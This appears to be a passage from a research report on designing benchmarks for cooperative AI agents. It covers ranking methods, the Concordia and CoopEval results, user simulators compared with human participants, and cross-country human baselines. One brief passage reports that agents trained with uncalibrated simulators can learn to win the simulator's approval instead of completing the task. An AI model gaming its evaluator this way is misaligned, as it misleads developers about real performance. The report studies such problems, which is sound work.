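A designer who publishes A's and B's scores for each class can leave the weights to the reader. It also helps to publish the share of conflicts at which the ranking changes, here 27%, because a company may know whether conflicts make up closer to 5% or 50% of its own cases without knowing the exact figure. If one agent did better in every class, it would rank first whatever the weights.

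Readers want a ranking, so if the designer publishes two columns, somebody will probably average them, which gives conflicts a weight of 50% that nobody has argued for. The designer can avoid this by offering default weights, explaining them and showing how the ranking changes under other weights.

Another option is to require a minimum score in each class. With a minimum of 0.5, A fails and B passes, however rare conflicts are. This suits cases where good conduct in one class can't make up for bad conduct in another, as when an agent is helpful to its own user and dishonest with everyone else. The exact minimum is still a judgement, and a slightly lower one could pass an agent that scores 0.49.

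Minimums also need a lot of data. If an agent's true success rate is 70% in each of ten classes, and each class has 20 scenarios, the agent has about an 11% chance of scoring below a 60% minimum in any given class and about a 70% chance of doing so in at least one. A designer can reduce this risk by using fewer classes, running more scenarios in each, or failing an agent only when its score is clearly below the minimum.

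### The Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia Contest, which Smith and colleagues describe, is one of the fullest attempts so far to rank agents across different kinds of mixed-motive situations. Participants designed agents that acted by writing text, and another language model worked out what happened as a result. The scenarios came from five settings:

- In Pub Coordination, friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
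- In Haggling, fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide whether to strike. A strike raises everybody's wages if enough of them join, but each loses pay by striking.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers on side.
- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt.

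Each agent played two roles. When it was a resident, copies of it made up most of the group and the organisers' agents were the minority. This showed whether its way of cooperating held up when a few others behaved differently. When it was a visitor, it joined a group made up mostly of the organisers' agents and had to fit in with their habits.

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the software around it, such as memory and planning. The organisers tested the agents on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Several teams said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios.

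The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from each scenario's lowest possible score to its highest, but came close to 0.9 in one scenario. The average was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. A different mix of scenarios would therefore have changed the overall average. The fourteen scenarios also can't be divided evenly among the five settings, so giving each scenario equal weight counted some settings more than others.

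The figure of 0.426 is weak evidence about current agents, because Gemma 2 was small even by 2024 standards and is now old. The partners were also all programs, so the contest did not measure how well any of the agents would have cooperated with people.

### From scores to a ranking

Smith and colleagues ranked the agents mainly by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. It turns wins and losses into ratings, and the gap d between two ratings gives the higher-rated agent's expected share of wins:

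1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

The agent that won the contest was 24 points behind the leader in the first round. According to the formula, the leader would have beaten it only about 53% of the time.

Elo ratings count which agent did better in each comparison, but not by how much, so using them is another choice of weights. If agent A always beats agent B when interests agree and always loses when interests conflict, A has the higher Elo rating until conflicts make up half of the test. If the agents are ranked by average score instead, B takes the lead when conflicts reach 27% of the test, because B's advantage in conflicts is much larger than A's advantage elsewhere.

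Smith and colleagues also tried voting rules, which treat each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents. Copeland's method gives an agent a point for every rival it beats in most scenarios. Ranked Pairs goes through the head-to-head results from most to least lopsided and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. The table shows the five finalists and the baseline agent that played alongside them.

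| Agent | First round, Elo | First round, Copeland | First round, Ranked Pairs | Final, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1st | 1st | joint 1st | 6th |
| fluffyagent | 2nd | 4th | 3rd | 2nd |
| super_agent | 3rd | 6th | joint 1st | 4th |
| cgcal | 4th | joint 2nd | 8th | 1st |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5th | 5th | 5th | 3rd |
| Baseline | 16th | joint 14th | 14th | 5th |

Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents came out strongest under every ranking method. This is true of the final but not of the first round, where cgcal ranked from joint second to eighth across the three methods. If the final had been limited to the top five under Ranked Pairs, the eventual winner would have missed it. Megamind, which led the first round, came last on Elo in the final, when the finalists played one another.

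No single ranking method is the correct one. Voting rules make sense when scores in different scenarios can't be compared, such as coins earned in a market and villages saved from raiders. But they count a narrow win the same as a large one, so they suit a benchmark poorly if a large failure matters more than several small advantages. A designer should choose the method before seeing the results and publish the scores behind the ranking.

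### When nearly every scenario rewards cooperation

The designers built most of the contest's scenarios so that agents would do well by finding mutual gains. They included some uncooperative partners in the final test, but these were the exception. This imbalance has two drawbacks.

An agent can score well without judging when to cooperate. Suppose a naive agent cooperates with everyone, scoring 1 where cooperation is the right choice and 0 where the partner is setting a trap, while a more careful agent scores 0.85 in both situations. The naive agent has the higher average if traps make up less than 15% of the test, even though most people would rather have the careful agent handle their money.

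The other drawback is that the test mostly measures capability. To measure propensity as well, it needs situations where an agent could gain by exploiting someone without facing consequences.

Even in the contest's own scenarios, people could disagree about which choice deserves the higher score. In the strike, the workers gain by sticking together but leave their boss worse off, and an employer might call this collusion.

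### The rules around a situation

How an agent behaves in a conflict also depends on what happens if somebody cheats. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models against one another in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played each game once without any protection, and then under rules that game theorists have shown can support cooperation:

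- With repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- With reputation, players get a new partner each round but can see how that partner behaved recently. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- With mediation, players can hand their decision to a program whose rules everyone knows in advance.
- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

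The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 points, shows why the last two work. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay the victim 20 points. Defecting on a cooperator now earns 17 instead of 37, which is less than the 30 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector now earns 20, which is more than the 17 for mutual defection, so even a selfish player should cooperate whatever the other player does.

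A mediator could instead promise to cooperate for both players if both sign up, and to defect on behalf of anyone who signs up alone. Signing up then never leaves a player worse off, and if both sign up, they get 30 points each. In the experiment, the models had to propose the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on which to use.

The table gives average earnings, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. A model can score above 1 under contracts because other players may pay it.

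| Rules | All six models | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Nearly all the models defected almost every time in games without protection, but the same models recovered 80% of the possible gains when contracts were available. Testing only unprotected games would have made them look incapable of cooperation, while testing only games with contracts would have made most of them look reliable.

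The models' ranking also changes with the rules. Of the six models, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning did best under contracts and worst under both versions of reputation, while Qwen3-30B did best under both versions of reputation. The margins of error are wide, especially for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under contracts, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But someone choosing an agent for a marketplace that relies on customer reviews would care most about the reputation rows, and an average over all six rows could lead them to the wrong model.

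These scores measure how much each model earned, not how cooperative it was. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, still cooperated about half the time in most of the unprotected games. It scored lowest in those games because the other models took advantage of it.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied how much weight each model had as a partner. They started with equal numbers of each model, then repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more, as if users were switching to the better performers. After 1,000 steps, the average score had risen from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition and fallen from 0.07 to 0.02 without protection. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from second best to second worst as the mix of partners changed.

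All the players were AI agents, and newer models have since surpassed most of them. Their instructions were to maximise their own points, so the results are better evidence of the models' capability than of their propensity to cooperate.

A designer has to weight each set of rules as well as each kind of situation. Agents that negotiate for companies will often work under enforceable contracts, but an agreed price may not be binding, as the car owner found when the dealer revoked the chatbot's offer. Testing the same negotiation with and without a binding agreement would show how much an agent's good behaviour depends on the threat of enforcement.

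The two sets of weights can't be chosen independently, because a rule that helps in one situation may not help in another. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, where trust is all the players need to cooperate. Contracts were the most effective protection in the social dilemmas, but they were the only one that did not solve the stag hunt for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, perhaps because negotiating a contract made a simple situation harder to understand.

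## Whom the agent is tested with

An agent that bargains well with a patient customer may do badly with a suspicious one, so designers have to choose a benchmark's partners as carefully as its situations. The partners can be people, language models playing people, models fitted to records of human play, or scripted programs. All the players in the Concordia contest were programs. In many benchmarks of agents that serve a user, a language model called a user simulator plays the user. Recent experiments have found that these simulators differ from people enough to change a benchmark's results.

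### Four kinds of partner

| Partner | Cost | What a tester can repeat exactly | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About ten minutes of paid time per short task, plus recruitment | The instructions, but not the person | Anyone the recruiters don't reach, and anyone with a real stake in the result |
| Language model playing a person | Computing time | Most of the test, as long as the same model stays available | People who are terse, vague or quick to complain |
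| Model fitted to human records | Collecting the records, then very little | Everything | People and situations missing from the records |
| Scripted program | The designer's time, then very little | Everything | Anyone who behaves in a way the designer didn't think of |

The ten-minute estimate comes from *Lost in Simulation*, in which Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four short shopping tasks. At that pace, having people do 165 tasks three times each would take 70 to 85 hours per agent.

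A language model retains nothing between tests, but its developer can withdraw it. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the original paper on their benchmark had, but Anthropic had already retired it.

To fit a model to human records, researchers train it to predict a person's next move at each moment of a game. In a test, the model makes the move it predicts. A model fitted to many people can play like none of them. Suppose 80% of the cooks in a set of Overcooked records always pass onions and 20% never do. A single model fitted to all of them may pass an onion 80% of the time, so the agent never plays with a cook who never passes them. Fitting a separate model to each type of cook would help, but records of varied human play are scarce, which is partly why *CollabBench*, a benchmark described below, uses language models instead.

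Scripts are best for answering a narrow question, such as whether an Overcooked agent accepts onions left on the counter. But a script can't react to an agent that does something unexpected, such as asking a question.

### Replacing the simulated customer with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of simulators with people. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for an airline and a shop. In each of the benchmark's 165 tasks, a customer wants something, such as a return or a new flight. The agent has to follow company policy and make the right changes to a database. A program then checks the database and scores the agent 1 or 0.

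A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues instead gave the customer's instructions to 451 people in the United States, keeping the tasks and the agent (GPT-5.2) the same. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which also showed how much people differ. Then 31 language models played the same customers.

The researchers scored each simulator on the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six parts:

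- communication style, such as how long and how polite the messages are
- information pattern, or how much the customer reveals and how early
- clarification, or how often the customer expresses doubt, asks what the agent means or pushes back
- error reaction, which covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan
- outcomes, or whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people
- evaluation, or whether the simulator rates the agent as people do

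Each of the first four parts averages several measurements. If M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one, a measurement scores

100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

To score outcomes, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured the gap at each level between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks, to get the expected calibration error. An error of 0.119 gives an outcome score of 88.1. The evaluation score is calculated similarly, by subtracting the average difference in survey ratings from the score for a perfect match.

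| Part of the index | People compared with each other | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 44.1 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 67.1 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 48.9 | 56.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 45.3 | 80.0 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 86.0 |
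| Evaluation | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 61.7 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. More capable models were not reliably better at playing people. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human also fell short, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent instead of playing the user.

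The index also weights its parts equally, which can hide a simulator's strength in one of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, but its outcomes matched the human ones as closely as the groups of people matched each other. A tester who only wants a realistic success rate might therefore choose a different simulator from one who wants realistic conversations. Zhou and colleagues recommend publishing the score for each part separately.

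### Why easy customers raise the score

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asks for a name and a postcode, and the order number if the customer has it. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. A person typed only a name and postcode, got an authentication error, tried again with a username, and later said "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order. That conversation took eight turns, and each extra turn gave the agent another chance to make a mistake.

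Simulators also help agents recover from their errors. As a simulator, GPT-4o suggested another approach in 19.1% of its messages, more than twice as often as people (8.4%). When an agent opened the wrong flight reservation, a person just repeated that it was wrong, so the agent had to find out what to do next. The simulated customer apologised and accepted changes to a different reservation.

A customer who rarely complains makes fewer difficult demands, such as one person's question, "why can't you just waive the fees". The agent then has to either refuse without losing the customer's cooperation or break company policy and fail the task. If no customer makes such a demand, the benchmark doesn't show which the agent would do.

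The simulators also rated the agent too favorably. GPT-5.1 rated it as more humanlike than people did, by 55% of the scale's range. A developer who relied on such ratings would miss much of what annoyed real users.

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues told a simulator, GPT-5 mini, to be more difficult on 50 tasks. Their prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and get frustrated after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people, and showed emotion less often. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Other prompts may work better, but a designer can't assume that a simulator behaves like an impatient person just because the prompt describes one.

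These comparisons probably still understate how difficult customers can be. The participants were paid to play a part, so nobody lost money if the refund failed. In the 50-task comparison, people expressed emotion in only 1.3% of their messages.

### Which speakers the simulators missed

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each shopping task from τ-bench five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks from each of the six success levels, from zero successes to five. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

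The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with the American participants and 50.0% with the simulator. These rates are close because much larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The gap averaged 15.1 percentage points across levels of success with the simulator.

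Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task with a true success rate of 30% fails five times in a row about 17% of the time, so luck puts some tasks in the wrong level. But every group of participants faced the same tasks and was compared with the same simulated results, so this kind of luck can't easily explain why the simulator fitted some groups much better than others.

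| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from the simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
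| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Among younger participants, the only age group recruited in all four countries, the simulator was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and for Indians. The agent's overall success rate with the simulator was 50.0%, which was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. Among participants aged 55 and over, the agent did 19 points worse with AAVE speakers, although that group had only 22 people. A company that tested its agent only on this simulator would not have noticed that the agent served some customers much worse than others.

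Adjusting the simulator narrowed the gap for some groups and widened it for others. Telling the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the average gap by 6.2 points for Indian participants and 4.9 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the gap by 7.9 points for India, made almost no difference for Nigeria and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

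The choice of simulator also affected the results. With the same agent, the success rate across all 115 shopping tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake a nine-point difference like this for an improvement in the agent.

Even when success rates with simulated customers and with people match, the failures may have different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of those with people. People more often misunderstood something or followed only part of their instructions. A developer who studied the simulated failures would work on the agent's accuracy, but real customers might benefit more from an agent that checks what they meant.

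### Distrust, vagueness, anger and bad faith

In customer service, the customer and the agent mostly have the same goal. A simulator's typical behavior could distort a test of cooperation even more when interests conflict, because simulators rarely resemble the partners who are hardest to cooperate with.

A distrustful car owner may not believe that the dealer will honour a chatbot's offer, and one dealer in fact didn't honour one. The agent then has to offer something the owner can check, such as a manager's written confirmation. With a simulator that accepts every assurance, a vague promise works just as well. Similarly, the agent never has to find out what an unclear partner wants if the simulator states its needs in the first message, or calm anybody down if the simulator never acts angry.

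Bad faith has the most predictable effect on scores. Wang and colleagues' promise-keeping agent earned only about 29 points a round because students so often broke their agreements with it. The same agent would have earned 70 with a simulated partner that kept every promise. A benchmark using that partner would have given a high score to an agent that people exploit.

Nobody knows how large such errors are. Both comparisons with people used customer service tasks, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other settings, such as open-ended social interactions. A similar experiment on bargaining would be more useful for a benchmark of cooperation than testing another simulated customer.

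### Benchmarks that vary the human's part

Two benchmarks from 2026 give the agent more varied partners. One, *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), has 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. GPT-4.1 plays the human by default, and the designers can vary this role in three ways.

Researchers can vary how much say the simulated human has, from none to full control. GPT-4.1, as the agent, completed 39.1% of coding tasks alone and 52.2% when it could consult the simulated human. Researchers can also limit the simulated human to answering questions, commenting on work, or approving and blocking actions. On tasks that required permission, the agent avoided unauthorised actions 51% of the time when the simulated human could only answer questions, and 100% of the time when it could only approve or block actions.

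Finally, they can change the human's personality. Each area has three personas, which in bargaining are a collaborator, a compromiser and an adversarial hard bargainer. The agent's success rate in bargaining varied by 63 percentage points (17 of the 27 tasks) across the three personas, while the best and worst of five models differed by 33 points with the standard partner. In the three customer service areas, personas changed success rates by less than 7 points. The score on a bargaining benchmark with only one kind of partner may depend more on that partner than on the agent.

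One setting in HAS-Bench also shows the weakness of scripts. The human volunteered useful information at a fixed turn, whatever the agent was doing, where a real person could have waited for a better moment. In coding and research, the agent completed 27 tasks that it had failed when it had to ask for help, but it failed 13 that it had completed when it had to ask. A language model reviewed those 13 failures and judged that the information came too early in seven and was redundant or distracting in six.

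Wu and colleagues checked whether their results depended on GPT-4.1 playing the human. On 60 tasks, the agent succeeded 15.0% of the time alone and between 26.7% and 40.0% of the time with four different simulators. Having a partner helped in every case, but the largest gain was more than twice the smallest. People took part only as reviewers, approving 91.1% of a sample of 79 scenarios. Their approval does not show whether a real hard bargainer would act like the simulated one.

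The partners in *CollabBench* (2026) both talk and act. DeepSeek-V3.1 plays a teammate in Overcooked and in a game about household chores, following one of 15 profiles. To create the profiles, the designers told several language models to play with low, medium or high levels of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They grouped similar behaviour and had a model summarise each group. Another model then checked that each player's reasoning fitted its personality and that its actions fitted its reasoning.

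Teams with these partners needed 9.3% more steps to finish the chores and scored 23.1% less in Overcooked than teams without assigned personalities. Partners who hesitated or avoided communicating did especially badly. But a simulated anxious player can follow its profile consistently and still behave unlike any anxious person. And since both players always share a goal, none of the profiles tests how an agent handles a conflict of interest.

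CollabBench included a small test in which fifteen people, with an average age of about 22, played the chores game with three versions of one model. Two versions had trained with simulated partners, and both finished in fewer steps than the original. Participants preferred the version also trained to be helpful, trustworthy and empathetic, and described the other trained version as efficient but cold. So some of what an agent learns from simulated partners can carry over to people, at least to young adults playing a friendly game.

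### Calibrating simulators on a small human sample

Defenders of simulators can reply that simulators don't need to be perfect if testers correct them using a few conversations with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with the agents to see whether the ranking holds.

In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) present a system that turns the behaviour in a recorded conversation into instructions for a language model, which then plays a similar user. On 483 of the human conversations from τ-bench tasks, it reproduced success rates, types of failure and the results of particular conversations better than other persona-based methods. They also found that the methods that sounded most human were not always the best at reproducing results, so checking that a simulator sounds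 natural is not enough to calibrate it.

A calibrated simulator would also have to work for agents it was not calibrated on. Here is an invented example in which people do 50 of the 165 tasks with each of two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the simulator, all 165 tasks | 75% | 70% |
| Success with the simulator, the 50 shared tasks | 76% | 70% |
| Success with people, the 50 shared tasks | 62% | 66% |
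| Corrected estimate for all 165 tasks | 61% | 66% |

The simulator overstates agent A's score by 14 points and agent B's by only 4, so correcting the scores puts B ahead of A. A tester who measured the error only for agent B and subtracted 4 points from both scores would still rank A first. The two large comparisons of simulators with people each used a single agent, so neither shows whether simulators rank agents as people would.

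The error is likely to vary between agents. According to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), uncalibrated simulators tend to agree with an agent's mistakes, and an agent trained with them can learn to win their approval instead of completing the task. The simulator will then overstate that agent's performance more than that of an agent trained in another way. Better simulators may reduce the problem. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a simulator built from human conversations did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5, even with nine kinds of user they had not met in training, although those users were also language models.

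The human sample also can't be very small. With 50 conversations and a true success rate of about 64%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 13 points, which is too wide to rank the two agents discussed above. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 356 conversations per agent, or 50 to 60 hours of participants' time. The tester needs enough people from each group of speakers, and has to keep the conversations used to adjust the simulator separate from those used to check it.

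In a benchmark of cooperation, the simulator has to match people's average behaviour and also change its behaviour when the agent does, as people would. In Wang and colleagues' study, students cooperated more with the fair agent than with the more generous one. A simulator could match their average cooperation rate exactly and still cooperate more with the generous agent, which would put the two agents in the wrong order. To rule this out, testers would have to let people and the simulator each play with several agents that behave differently, including some that break promises, and check that both respond the same way.

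## Which people supply the comparison figure

When an agent is tested with real people, the result still has to be compared with something. If people cooperate with the agent in 85% of rounds, that is impressive when they cooperate with each other in 76% but disappointing when they do so in 90%. In 2026 two researchers compared the same AI model with both human figures and changed their conclusion as a result.

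The reference population is the group of people whose behaviour supplies the comparison figure. If they play each other under the same rules used when the agent plays with a person, their result is the human–human baseline.

### One chatbot and two human baselines

In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, people played seven games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier against a chatbot running on GPT-5.2. Participants knew they were playing an AI, and the chatbot kept no memory from one game to the next. One group could chat with it for two minutes before every round, and another for three minutes before the first round of each game.

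The first version of the paper, from spring 2026, had 126 participants and no human pairs. Anwar and Georgalos took the human figures from their reanalysis of an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler that had the same payoffs, chance of another round and number of games. In the last three games, people in both chat groups cooperated with the AI in 82% to 83% of rounds. Dvorak and Fehrler's human pairs had cooperated in 94% of rounds with one chat per game and 99% with a chat before every round. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that cooperation with the AI levelled off below the human rate.

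The October 2026 version, which has 234 participants, adds a group that played the AI without chat and a group of human pairs who chatted before every round. The table compares cooperation rates when players could chat before every round.

| Who played | All seven games | Last three games |
|---|---|---|
| People with the AI | 85% | 83% |
| Dvorak and Fehrler's human pairs | 90% | 99% |
| Anwar and Georgalos's human pairs | 76% | 80% |

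Across all seven games, people cooperated with the AI 5 points less than the borrowed pairs cooperated with each other, but 8 points more than the new pairs did. The 8-point lead is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 17 points. Still, Anwar and Georgalos now conclude that people who can talk to the AI cooperate with it no less than with a person. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated was 14 points higher with the AI.

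The borrowed experiment also differed in its rules. Players saw each other's moves correctly only 90% of the time, and their points depended on what they saw. Two cooperators therefore earned an average of 27 points each instead of 30. To prefer grim trigger to constant defection, a player had to think there was at least a 40% chance that the partner would follow grim trigger too, compared with 27% without the errors.

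These errors should have made cooperation harder, so they don't explain why the borrowed pairs who chatted before every round cooperated more than the new ones. Differences in the participants or in how the sessions were run may have mattered more. Even the new human pairs did not perfectly match the people who played the AI, since the pairs played at another laboratory and had less time to chat.

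The errors could help explain why, without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds, while Dvorak and Fehrler's human pairs cooperated in 26%. Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs without chat, and they sensibly decline to interpret the difference.

Anwar and Georgalos's figures for the AI alone don't have this problem. A single chat before each game raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. Among the pairs borrowed from Dvorak and Fehrler, chatting before every round added 11 points to the effect of a single chat. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later chats to repair cooperation after a defection, which they rarely had to do with an AI that opened almost every game by cooperating. Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs also had to clear up false reports of defection.

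The new baseline also changed how people's strategies looked. In the first version, a statistical model classed 71% of the borrowed players as unconditional cooperators in the last three games with repeated chat, compared with 12% of the people playing the AI. This made people seem guarded towards the AI. In the October version, the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation when playing the AI and tit-for-tat when playing a person. These estimates are imprecise because the two strategies look identical until somebody defects, which was rare. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

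A developer could have drawn opposite lessons from the two versions. In the first, Anwar and Georgalos suggested that AI agents might need to respond to people's emotions to close the gap. In the second, they conclude that an agent needs a chance to agree on a rule and has to keep to it, but doesn't need to use emotional language.

### Do people cooperate equally everywhere?

A benchmark designer could reasonably borrow a human figure from another country if people cooperated about equally everywhere, and the largest review of the evidence suggests they do. In *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022) combined 1,506 studies of cooperation between strangers in 70 societies. After adjusting for ten features of how researchers ran the studies, they found very little variation between societies. None of the factors they tested, such as religion, trust and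 the rule of law, explained the remaining variation.

Experiments repeated in many places have found large differences in how often people cooperate. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, gave the same choice to 50,339 people in representative samples from 125 countries. In the American version, each person could take $100 or $70. If two strangers from the same country both took $70, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% cooperated by taking the smaller amount, but the share ranged from 28% in Egypt to about 92% in the most cooperative countries, which included Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. Two randomly paired people from the same country would both cooperate 8% of the time at the bottom of this range and 84% of the time at the top.

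Andre and colleagues also cite public goods experiments that Henrich and colleagues ran in seven small-scale societies. Cooperation varied substantially there too, and was related to how much people traded in markets and how important cooperation was to local life.

Differences also appear among people who are alike in age and education. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Each member of a four-person group received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. If everyone contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens, but a member who kept all 20 while the others contributed everything earned 44.

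In one version, members could then pay one token to take three away from another member. If the three contributors each spend two tokens on punishing the free rider, the free rider loses 18 and ends up with 26, less than the 32 from contributing. In cities such as Boston and Melbourne, people mostly punished free riders. In others, such as Muscat and Athens, they also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, partly in revenge for earlier punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative. Without it, they ranged from about 25% to 58%.

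Several limits of the review's data could explain why its findings differ from these results. According to Andre and colleagues, 85% of the studies in the review used students or other unrepresentative groups, and 80% used Western samples. That leaves only about 300 studies for all the non-Western societies. The studies also differed in group size, payment and whether players could talk or punish. Even after statistical adjustment, such differences can hide real variation between countries, especially where there are few studies.

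The experiments may also have exaggerated how much people's general willingness to cooperate varies. Someone who takes the $100 may be reluctant to cooperate, or may not care about a climate charity. People in countries with higher cooperation rates in this game tend to donate more blood, which suggests the game measures something broader than support for that charity. But its results explained only about 9% of the variation across 42 countries in a separate prisoner's dilemma experiment. So a designer who needs a human figure for one game can't safely use one from another game, even in the same country.

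People with similar dispositions can also behave differently because they expect different things of each other. Gaechter and Weber, who studied four countries, suggest that differences between societies likely come from punishment and from beliefs about others, combined with a willingness to match what others do. These beliefs are often wrong, and Frankfurt School's *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports that people in the global study expected only 47% of their compatriots to cooperate, when 69% did. Simple information about what others thought and did made people more cooperative, so one sentence in a test's instructions could raise the human baseline.

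A benchmark designer can account for national differences without determining how deep they go. If an agent will serve customers in Egypt and Sweden, the designer can run the same test in both countries and compare each result with that of local human pairs.

### The same machine in Japan and the United States

The choice of country also matters because people in different countries treat machines differently. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each participant played one game with either a person or an AI. The AI was a simple program that cooperated as often as people in the same country had in the same role, so its cooperation rate could not explain any difference in how people treated it.

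Some participants played a prisoner's dilemma and others a trust game. In the trust game, the first player could stop, leaving both with 30 points, or trust the second player with the decision. The second could give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Second players already knew that the first had trusted them, so fear of being cheated couldn't be their reason for taking the 100 points. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

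| Situation | Japan, with a person | Japan, with the AI | US, with a person | US, with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player in the trust game | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Americans repaid the AI's trust less than half as often as they repaid a person's, while people in Japan repaid it about 85% as often. People who had exploited the AI later rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

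The 10-point gap in Japan could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a gap of around 25 points. There is stronger evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. Karpus and colleagues collected the Japanese data in 2021, before most people had talked to a modern chatbot, so the figures may now be different in both countries.

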